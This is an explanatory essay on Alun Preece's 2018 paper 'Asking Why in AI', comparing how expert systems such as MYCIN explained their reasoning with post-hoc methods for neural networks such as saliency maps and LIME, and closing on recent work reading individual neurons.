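# Alun Preece's 2018 paper "Asking 'Why' in AI" on explainable intelligent systems

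## The paper and its claim

*Asking 'Why' in AI* (2018) is an article by Alun Preece, a computer scientist at Cardiff University. It is about explainability in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning how far a system can explain its outputs in a way people can understand. Wiley's journal *Intelligent Systems in Accounting, Finance and Management* accepted the article on 29 January 2018 and published it in volume 25, issue 2, pages 63 to 72. Other researchers have cited it more than a hundred times.

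Interest in explainability was rising in 2018 because of deep learning, the technique behind that decade's advances in recognising images and speech. Preece proposed to examine explainability "from the perspective of classical AI", the older tradition in which people wrote a program's knowledge as explicit rules. According to the abstract, the basic problems are old, and parts of the earlier research could help with them.

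This account is based on the paper's abstract and two companion papers that Preece wrote with colleagues later the same year. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) examines who wants explanations and what for. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) covers the use of AI by public bodies.

### Expert systems and neural networks

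An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. For example, a bank might build one to decide on loans, with a rule that refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their annual income. A person wrote that rule in terms other people can read, and the program can record which rules it applied. If an applicant asks why the bank refused, the bank can point to the rule, though the applicant may dislike it or find it badly explained.

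Such programs were a commercial success for a while. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in *AI in the UK* (2018), gives the example of software for working out antibiotic doses, and cites a 1989 estimate that over half of Fortune 500 companies were developing or maintaining expert systems. Enthusiasm then faded because the systems were expensive, needed frequent updating, and tended to become less accurate as their builders added rules.

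In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing the rule. In the bank's case, the examples are records of past loans and how they turned out. A training procedure adjusts the program until it predicts those outcomes well. A neural network, one kind of program that learns this way, consists of simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, and passes a signal on if the result exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and thresholds. A deep neural network has many layers.

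The Lords committee illustrates the idea with a picture of a turtle. The first layer registers pixel values, the next detects edges, later layers detect combinations of edges and then features, and the last gives the answer "turtle". The diagram is tidier than a real network, since training determines what each unit responds to and no programmer labels the units afterwards. If the bank replaced its expert system with a deep neural network, a very large collection of weights would replace the rule about debts. The bank could print out every weight, but this would not help the applicant understand the decision.

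That is the plain sense in which people call these models "black boxes". The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) records another use of the term, for systems whose workings a company conceals because they are proprietary. A company could conceal an expert system in the same way. Preece's argument concerns cases where developers have full access to a model and still struggle to account for its behaviour.

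### Preece's background

Preece came to this question from work on expert systems. After a doctorate in computer science at Swansea, Preece spent five years in research at Concordia University in Montréal and the University of Savoie, then 13 years at Aberdeen, before taking a chair in intelligent systems at Cardiff in December 2007. An online biography, *Alun Preece's Bio*, last updated in 2015, says of the early research, "I used to worry about verification and validation of AI software." Verification means checking that the developers built a system correctly, and validation means checking that it is the system its users need.

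The worry produced substantial work, including Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh's (1992) *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, which surveyed ways to find errors in an expert system by searching its rules for four kinds of anomaly: redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency. In the bank's program, a rule is redundant if the bank could delete it without changing any decision. The rules are ambivalent if they both accept and refuse the same applicant, circular if two of them each depend on the other's conclusion, and deficient if they give no answer for, say, someone self-employed. A person or a program can find all of these faults by reading the rules, but a neural network has no such rules to read.

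In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American practice, Preece also described validation as the source of the evidence users need to decide whether a system is reliable, and held that it ultimately settles whether a project succeeds. The companion papers of 2018 connect explanation to the same two activities, debugging by developers and decisions by users about whether to trust a system. Preece therefore knew the older field from experience, which is a good reason to take the comparison seriously, but also to check it, since someone who spent years on expert systems has some stake in their still being relevant.

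The paper also has a military background. It appears, dated April 2018, in the archive of the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a basic research programme that the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran from 2016 to 2021 with a consortium of universities and companies led by IBM. About 70 academic and research staff took part. Preece was the UK academic technical area lead throughout and, according to Cardiff University's *Professor Alun Preece*, had held the same role in the preceding alliance from 2006 to 2016.

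Explanation mattered to these sponsors because they expected soldiers and analysts to use AI alongside partners from other countries in fast-changing situations. DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) lists among its aims helping people "rapidly achieve an appropriate degree of trust" in AI when they make high-stakes decisions. The word "appropriate" matters because an explanation that persuades people to trust a bad system does harm. The agreement behind the alliance also funded both companion papers.

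### Why the question was pressing in 2018

Organisations had begun to use machine learning for decisions about people, such as sifting job applicants, predicting whether offenders would reoffend and helping with diagnoses. The Lords committee heard that deep learning systems often involve so many stages of processing that even their developers cannot be sure which factors led to a given decision. The committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. It added that this might mean delaying the deployment of deep neural networks.

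The committee's witnesses did not all agree. Some thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose reasons can also be impenetrable. A group from the University of Edinburgh, who called the decisions of deep learning "completely unintelligible", proposed licensing critical systems based on standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked internally. On that view, explanation is one of several ways to get assurance, and perhaps not the best. The committee published its report in April 2018, about eleven weeks after the journal had accepted Preece's paper, so the report is evidence of the debate at the time but cannot have been one of the paper's published sources.

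The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, took effect in May 2018. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Many commentators read the regulation as creating a "right to explanation", but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. One difficulty is that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in its recitals, which are non-binding interpretive notes. Another is that Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the Lords committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, because a human usually makes the final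 decision.

The law has since become clearer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), announced a ruling on an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used the customer's personal data, clear enough to understand and to challenge. It suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result, and held that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Expert-system researchers had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, when they found that an accurate record of a program's steps can leave its users as puzzled as before.

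The vocabulary, however, was inconsistent. The Lords committee noted that its witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably. It settled on "intelligibility" for the whole subject and reserved "explainability" for systems that can set out the information and logic behind their decisions. Preece, Harborne and colleagues quote the committee (they misdate the report to 2017 and call it a government one) and observe that machine learning researchers had come to prefer "interpretability", while others wrote of "legibility". Two years later the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology still found the terms inconsistent. This matters for assessing Preece's argument because, if "explanation" meant one thing to the builders of expert systems and means another to people who study neural networks, the two groups could be using the same word for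 different problems.

### Three claims

The abstract makes three claims in two sentences, and they need quite different kinds of support.

One of the paper's claims is that deep learning has revived a research area that dates from the 1970s. Most of this can be checked against dated publications, which support Preece. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes explainability as a vibrant field as early as the 1970s and dates its return to 2016. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large literature review, finds three successive generations of explanation systems: expert systems, then intelligent tutoring programs and other systems that fitted their explanations to the user and the context, and, from the mid-2010s, work on modern machine learning. The review also describes an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when there was little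 new research.

Two qualifications seem fair, though neither weakens the claim much. Some work continued through the winter, for instance on programs that reason from past cases or with probabilities, so "reviving" is a little strong for those areas. And deep learning was not the only cause of the revival. The 2020 account also attributes it to industrial companies, which needed explanations to build safety-critical systems.

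The claim that the fundamental problems are "far from new" compares two technologies, so establishing it requires more than dates. Someone has to name the problems and find them both in the record of expert systems and in neural networks. The companion papers begin to do this. Preece, Harborne and colleagues observe that in both periods developers wanted explanations to check how a system was working, and users wanted assurance that they could trust its output.

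By itself this shows rather little, since the builders of any complicated machine want to find its faults and the people who depend on it want reassurance. The comparison is stronger if explanations of neural networks disappoint people for the same reasons that explanations of expert systems did. But an expert system starts out with rules that somebody can read, which a deep neural network lacks. For this reason, according to the 2019 review, modern developers are likely to have trouble producing even the simple explanations that critics found inadequate in the early 1980s. Preece could therefore be right about the problem of turning a record of a system's workings into something useful to a person, but wrong about the problem of getting a readable record in the first place.

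The remaining claim, that elements of the earlier work "offer routes" to explainable AI, is a forecast, so nothing published by January 2018 could have proved it. Good evidence would be a later method that takes an idea from expert-system research, applies it to neural networks, and helps people more than methods that lack the idea. Similarity alone is weaker evidence. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, let its users ask why it had *not* reached some other conclusion. The European court's suggestion about different data is similar, but that does not show that one came from the other. The 2019 review predicts that developers will relearn many of the old lessons by building new systems, which would mean that the old ideas were good but the old papers did not help anyone.

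The forecast is also modestly worded. "Elements" and "routes" commit Preece to very little, and a single useful borrowing would make the sentence true, so the interesting question is how much of the older research is useful. I see some reason to expect that a fair amount is. According to Preece, Harborne and colleagues, researchers arrived at their stronger methods of explanation only when the expert-systems boom was effectively over, and the methods gained little traction at the time. Their limited use owed more to this timing than to any failure in practice.

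## How expert systems answered "why" and "how"

Stanford University researchers built the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, including which organism was probably responsible and which antibiotics to give. They published detailed accounts of how it explained its advice and, later, of where the explanations failed, so it is a good case for seeing what the earlier research offered.

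MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collected the rules that could settle the goal and checked whether their conditions held. If a condition was still unknown, resolving it became a new goal, and the program tried further rules or prompted the physician at the terminal for an answer.

### Rules that a program could read

The builders wrote the rules in LISP, a programming language few physicians could have followed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, describe how the program translated the rules into English. Each rule combined a few elements from a library of 60 primitives, such as one that checked whether a property had a given value and another that recorded a conclusion. Each primitive had a template with blanks, which the program filled in to translate the rule. It translated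 Rule 009 to say that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*.

The templates also let the program search its own rules. To list the rules that could identify *Neisseria*, it searched the rules about identity for those with *Neisseria* in the conclusion slot. The team could add a rule without writing an explanation for it, as long as they built the rule from existing primitives. The program generated the English from the same rule it ran, so changing the rule also changed its explanation.

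A physician who wants to understand one piece of advice also needs to know which rules MYCIN used. MYCIN recorded these in a history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. When a rule created a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal beneath it. The history tree is a rule trace, a record of the rules an expert system tried and the conclusions it drew. Almost everything MYCIN could explain came from reading the tree up or down.

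### From RULE to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's builders wanted it to explain its reasoning from early on, but explanation was not their main focus at first. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN team, traces the explanation facility to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, had added a command called RULE, which displayed in LISP the rule that had led to the current question. At the project's weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician, so they devised a way to translate the rules. This was MYCIN's only explanation facility when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

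At about the same time, an essay by Gorry, of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prompted the team to go further. Gorry's group had built a program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure by calculating the best decision, but Gorry doubted that good decisions were enough. For experts to use and improve such a program, it had to identify its steps and facts in terms physicians could understand, so that they could correct them. RULE did not meet this requirement because it showed only one step. Randall Davis, who had since joined the project, expanded RULE into WHY, added the history tree, and wrote a second command, HOW. RULE remained available to users who wanted only the current rule, as the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows.

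Scott and colleagues print a session that uses both of the new commands. After fourteen other questions, MYCIN asks whether a patient acquired an infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program first shows how it has interpreted the request. It then displays its current goal, to determine the category of the organism, followed by Rule 037, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that is also true, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

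When the user asks WHY a second time, the program moves up one level of the tree. It needs the category to identify the organism. It displays Rule 003, which selects the members of the category whose oxygen requirements match and gives evidence of 0.9 for each.

HOW goes down the tree instead. When the user asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the display cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). The user then asks the same about the gram stain and gets the reply "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered. This reply marks where the program's inferences end and the physician's observations begin, so a physician who now doubts the laboratory result knows which answer to change.

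The tree also recorded conclusions MYCIN had not reached and rules it had not used. In another session, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program finds the one rule that could have concluded it, Rule 033, and reports that the rule requires a round organism, whereas this one was already known to be a rod. When the user asks why it did not use Rule 112, the program reports that the rule would have caused circular reasoning and offers to print the circle. To identify the organism, MYCIN needed a fact about an earlier organism, which depended on the oxygen requirement, which depended on the category, and Rule 112 needed the identity to supply the category. Circularity is one of the anomalies in Preece's 1992 survey, and here a user could come across a case of it by asking for an explanation.

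### What the numbers meant

MYCIN attached numbers called certainty factors to its rules. *Rule Certainty Factors* describes the calculation for a single rule, which multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by the strength of the rule.

The hospital question can serve as an illustration, though the published session does not print the result. Suppose the physician is sure about the stain and the shape, and sure that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. The weakest condition is then the oxygen requirement, which Rule 027 established at 0.8. Rule 037 has a strength of 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae, so

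min(1, 1, 0.8, 1) × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

For *Pseudomonas* the same rule would contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

In the printed session, the first WHY shows the rule's 0.8 but lists the oxygen requirement as established, without a figure. A physician who stopped there could easily mistake 0.8 for the program's confidence. HOW shows the other 0.8, but the physician would still have to know to multiply the two. Other commands came closer to giving the total. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, the program listed three rules with the running certainty after each, which rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then 0.74.

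A physician could inspect every step of MYCIN's calculation and still not know exactly what a figure such as 0.74 measured. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's builders first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule, the standard method in medical diagnosis programs, but gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

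### What physicians asked for

The team had assumed from the start that physicians would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe tested this with a questionnaire in 1980, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. They asked physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions about diagnosis and treatment came first, at 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Physicians rated never making an error in treatment planning at −0.25 and never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45.

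The MYCIN team's retrospective puts the number of physicians at 200, but the published results cover 146. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians who received the questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, but see no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The ranking looks fairly solid, since it barely changed after the course and varied little between groups of physicians. However, it reflects what physicians said they wanted from an imagined system, and the questionnaire did not show them a rule trace and ask whether it would be enough.

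### What WHY left out

In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group examined poor replies from MYCIN to find their causes. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, one large group of failures came from a lack of support knowledge, the causes and reasons that make a rule correct. The rules stated which conclusions followed from which conditions, but usually not why.

Two other faults concerned conversation. MYCIN did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to specify each question in full, whatever they had asked before. (Wallis and Shortliffe, whose own system is discussed below, credit it with a limited ability to adjust replies to the topic.) It also misinterpreted questions. It matched free-text questions against a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, which worked reasonably well for the small vocabulary of infectious disease. But the group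 found that word matching could not resolve some simple questions, which could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew, what patient information the program had, and what they had just been discussing.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that MYCIN took WHY to mean "How is this information useful?" A physician who typed it at the hospital question learned that the answer would feed into Rule 037. The reply did not explain why a gram-negative rod from outside a hospital is likely to belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, which many people would want to know when they ask why.

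Preece and colleagues, writing in October 2018, instead use "Why?" to ask for the rationale of a belief and "How?" to ask for the trace. In those terms, both of MYCIN's commands answered "How?", since each displayed part of the rule trace, and MYCIN could not answer "Why?". Davis had seen this limit when building the commands, and noted that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to respond to other readings of WHY. A claim that expert systems could explain "why" may therefore refer to either question.

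### Clancey and the missing reasons

William Clancey tried to teach medical students the experts' rules in MYCIN through a tutoring program called GUIDON, which would use the existing explanation facility. He expected this to be routine engineering and was surprised by how little the facility could do for a student.

One of the program's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The drug binds in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A physician who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance if the infection is dangerous enough to outweigh the damage, but a student who has only the rule has no basis for that judgment.

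Clancey found that when researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or were so slow and tentative that they clearly had not been going through the intermediate steps in practice. These steps stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced physician does not need to repeat them. If this is right, asking experts for their rules is a poor way to collect their reasons, however careful the questioning.

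There was also no obvious place to stop explaining. Each step in the tetracycline explanation has a further explanation, and the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggested going up a level instead, and connecting the rule to something the listener already accepts. For example, one rule links a low white blood cell count directly to three species of bacteria. The rule makes sense once you know that a low count means weakened immunity, which lets organisms that normally live in the body cause infections. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis this way, by relating each to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms.

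Some of the missing information was about strategy. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order. The author had a sensible reason for going from the general to the specific, but the program had no record of it. In other cases the order was arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the true answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" could be that one rule had a lower number.

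### Rebuilding the systems

NEOMYCIN, the successor to MYCIN, kept its strategy separate from its medical rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the team took the strategy out of those rules and rewrote it as 30 tasks and 74 "metarules", none of which mentions medicine. A task is a step such as testing a hypothesis, and a metarule gives a way of carrying it out.

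In a sample consultation, NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has a fever. When the user types WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether the patient has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asks about a history of granulomas, small clumps of inflamed tissue, and its reply to WHY is that they would make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis, but the first uses a metarule for strong evidence and the second uses one for moderate evidence. A user could also type ABSTRACT to see the general principle without the patient's details.

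The team had to change the program itself, not only its display, because explanations were incomplete wherever part of the strategy remained in ordinary program code. They rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. Hasling and colleagues also mention trials, without giving figures, which indicated that people need to understand the medical concepts before explanations of strategy are much use to them. NEOMYCIN could display its strategy but could not yet justify its metarules or explain their order. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN at the level of its rules.

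William Swartout designed XPLAIN, a system that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, to give the reasons behind its rules. As Wallis and Shortliffe describe it in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, an expert supplied medical knowledge to a "writer" program, which used it to construct the advising program and recorded its decisions. The explanations drew on this record and on the underlying medical principles. In the case of the bank, such a system would hold the principle that people with heavy debts are more likely to default, along with a record of how the writer program had derived the rule about half of annual income from it. An applicant could then learn why the rule existed as well as that it applied. These reasons would be the ones that had actually produced the rule, so nobody would have to reconstruct them later from an expert's memory. However, developers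 must begin with the principles, so the method offers little help with an existing program that was built without them.

Wallis and Shortliffe worked on how much of a causal explanation to show. Their prototype stored chains of causes, such as the one from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, and gave each concept a score for complexity. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. At level 3, the system explained that the overactive gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user at level 7 who asked about the bone would also learn about the cells and the chemical signal. A second score, for importance, could force a concept into the explanation however complex it was. The builders had to assign all these scores by hand. They also chose to put off the problem of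 understanding users' questions, so the kind of misreadings found in the seminars remained unsolved.

Most commercial products lacked these repairs. By 1990, according to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, almost all commercial expert system shells (ready-made packages to which a developer adds rules) had adopted rule traces as explanations. Most explained the rules themselves only with stock text that a developer had attached. Explanations like those of XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN required someone to supply knowledge that an ordinary set of rules did not contain. Most people who used an expert system at work would therefore have seen the kind of explanation whose faults the Stanford group had catalogued ten years earlier.

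## How deep learning is explained, and whether the problem is the same

A bank can keep a complete and exact record of every step its neural network takes. Suppose an applicant's income is scaled to 0.8 and their debts to 0.5. One unit in the first layer multiplies the income by 1.5 and the debts by −2, then adds the results to get 0.2. This is above the unit's threshold, so the unit passes 0.2 on to the next layer. The bank can log this number, called the unit's activation, and the activations of all the other units.

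It will also be nearly useless to the applicant. MYCIN's trace was readable because a person had written each rule as a statement about medicine. The 1.5 and the −2 came from training, and a unit's output need not match anything a loan officer has a word for. This unit looks like a crude measure of what the applicant can afford, but a unit several layers later may combine hundreds of such numbers. In the companion paper on stakeholders, Preece and colleagues therefore saw "no prospect" of getting intelligible reasoning traces from the activations of artificial neurons.

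### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Both companion papers take their account of the alternatives from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which separates transparency-based explanations from post-hoc ones. Transparency-based explanations draw on a model's inner workings, while post-hoc explanations are produced after the output and give people useful information about it, such as which past cases were similar, without necessarily showing how the model produced it.

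Lipton further divides transparency into three kinds. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Each of its parts may have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers patients whose blood pressure exceeds 150. Or researchers may understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Deep networks lacked this third kind in 2016, and Lipton adds that humans have none of the three.

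Rule-based systems do not automatically pass these tests either. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This supports Preece's comparison, because it makes the difference between the two technologies partly a matter of size. An expert system with ten thousand interacting rules has a readable trace for each decision, but nobody can hold the whole program in mind.

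Post-hoc explanation is also fairly close to ordinary human practice. Lipton points out that people may well decide by one process and explain by another. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they struggled to justify, seem to be an example.

### Saliency maps and similar cases

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a neural network's output. In the common version, a program calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for, say, "congested road", and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Preece and colleagues show one for a traffic camera image, with the regions that counted most towards "congested" in red.

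Lipton classes saliency maps as post-hoc. Preece and colleagues class them as transparency-based if the method uses the network's internal states, and as post-hoc if it only approximates the network from outside. The two kinds of map are hard to tell apart by looking at them. Preece and colleagues say in a footnote that their own traffic map came from software of the second kind, and they warn developers to tell users when a map is only an approximation.

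Saliency maps have a basic weakness: they describe the network's response to one exact input. Lipton writes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. By 2018, Preece and colleagues could already cite work that had found many such methods unstable or unreliable. They also worried that a map highlighting meaningless regions can make a sound system look alien, while one highlighting sensible regions can persuade people too easily unless they also see cases where the system gives a different answer.

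In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The cause was a statistical error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar false findings abound in AI. Saliency maps and several newer methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, even though such networks have learned nothing to explain. The paper recommends testing each explanation against an explicit alternative and stating how uncertain it is.

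To explain an output by example, software searches the training data for cases that produced similar activations in the network's hidden layers, instead of marking pixels in the image. For the traffic camera, Preece and colleagues show the image between two training images, one that the network rated slightly less likely to be congested and one slightly more likely. A bank could show a refused applicant several past applicants whom its network treated as similar, including some who got the loan. A related technique looks for the training cases that most influenced an output, which may not be the ones most similar to the case being explained.

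Specialists are used to this kind of argument. Doctors, for example, often cite case studies in support of a treatment. The examples are also real cases, so none of the evidence is invented. But readers have to work out for themselves what the cases have in common. An applicant who sees three refused people with large debts and short work histories does not know which of these factors counted, or whether the network relied on something else that all three shared.

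### LIME and the loan model

The traffic map was made with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a document or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies most like the original.

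Formally, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ is the same copy described in terms a person can follow, such as which words are present. The squared term measures the difference between the simple model's output and f's. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, so the weight shrinks as the copy becomes less similar, at a rate set by the width σ. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to cap the number of words or image patches in the explanation.

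An invented loan model with two inputs shows what this involves. The table gives its approval scores, followed by the scores from two simple models. Each simple model starts with a constant, adds an income weight if the applicant has a high income, and adds a low-debt weight if the applicant has low debt.

| Income | Debt | Loan model | Simple model, all four cases equal | Simple model, last case dropped |
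|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| Low | Low | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| High | High | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| Low | High | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.0 |

In the loan model, a high income adds 0.4 to the score when debt is low but only 0.1 when debt is high. A simple model can give income only one weight. If all four cases count equally, the best fit gives income the average of the two, 0.25, and gives low debt a weight of 0.35. The last row differs from the applicant in the first row in both income and debt, so there is an argument for ignoring it as too distant. The weights then become 0.40 and 0.50, and the simple model matches the other three cases perfectly but is badly wrong about the last. If the distant case counts for a fifth as much as each of the others, income gets a weight of 0.325.

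All of these are correct solutions to the problem LIME sets. The loan model stayed the same throughout, but the neighbourhood changed, and the person running the software chooses the neighbourhood. For the applicant in the last row, whose nearest neighbours are the two in the middle, dropping the first row gives income a weight of only 0.10. That difference is legitimate, because a higher income would help this applicant less. The difference between 0.25 and 0.40 for the same applicant is harder to defend to someone who wants to know how much income mattered.

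Real models have far too many possible inputs to list, so LIME samples them, which adds some chance variation. Ribeiro and colleagues say the weighting makes the method fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. The loan example involves no sampling, so more samples would not remove the ambiguity it shows.

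Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail if the model is very non-linear even close to the case being explained. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits and showing users the result. This would help, although in the loan example the version that fit perfectly did so by leaving out the awkward case.

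LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, which was not apparent from its accuracy. A developer can spot an error like that with only a rough explanation, but a refused applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the explanation's weights to be right.

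### Old problems and a new one

The people who built MYCIN would have recognised the complaint that an explanation can describe a system's workings and still leave its user puzzled. In the 1980s, according to Preece and colleagues, users could not follow rule traces because the program did not reason like a human expert. Users face much the same problem when a saliency map highlights a patch of road surface for no obvious reason.

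The problem of missing reasons also recurs. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. A perfect trace of this model would show that asthma reduced the risk score but leave out the reason, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the damage to children's teeth.

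The newer version of this fault is worse in that there may be no expert to ask about a learned pattern, so someone has to investigate whether a good reason for it exists at all. Medicine had a good reason for the tetracycline rule, and Clancey could add it as support knowledge. Preece's claim that the fundamental problems are old holds up well on both points, though the second problem has become more serious.

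The comparison fails on faithfulness. MYCIN generated its explanation from the rule it had just run. The explanation could be incomplete, and it could mislead a physician about the program's confidence, but if it cited Rule 037, the program had used Rule 037. LIME's weights of 0.25 and 0.40 come from a second model fitted afterwards, and appear nowhere in the loan model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the original model.

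An unfaithful explanation can also be hard to detect. If an expert system had random rules, it would print them and a physician would notice at once, but a random neural network can produce a plausible saliency map. Lipton also warned that developers who adjust explanations to please their audience may, intentionally or not, end up with ones that are plausible but false. This was a minor concern for rule traces but is probably the central one for post-hoc explanations. Research on expert systems offers little help with it, because the researchers could usually assume that the trace was accurate.

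### Can people now read the neurons?

This gap would narrow if people could read a network's workings. For several years most researchers thought they could not, at least at the level of single neurons (the units). The AI company Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the mixtures into cleaner "features", and studied those.

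Opinion began to shift in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in language models do as well as the learned features on one important measure, how few are needed to account for a behaviour. They used this result to trace circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together cause an output.

The strongest statement came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the original evidence of mixing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread that evidence, and that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about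 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be natural extensions, such as a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

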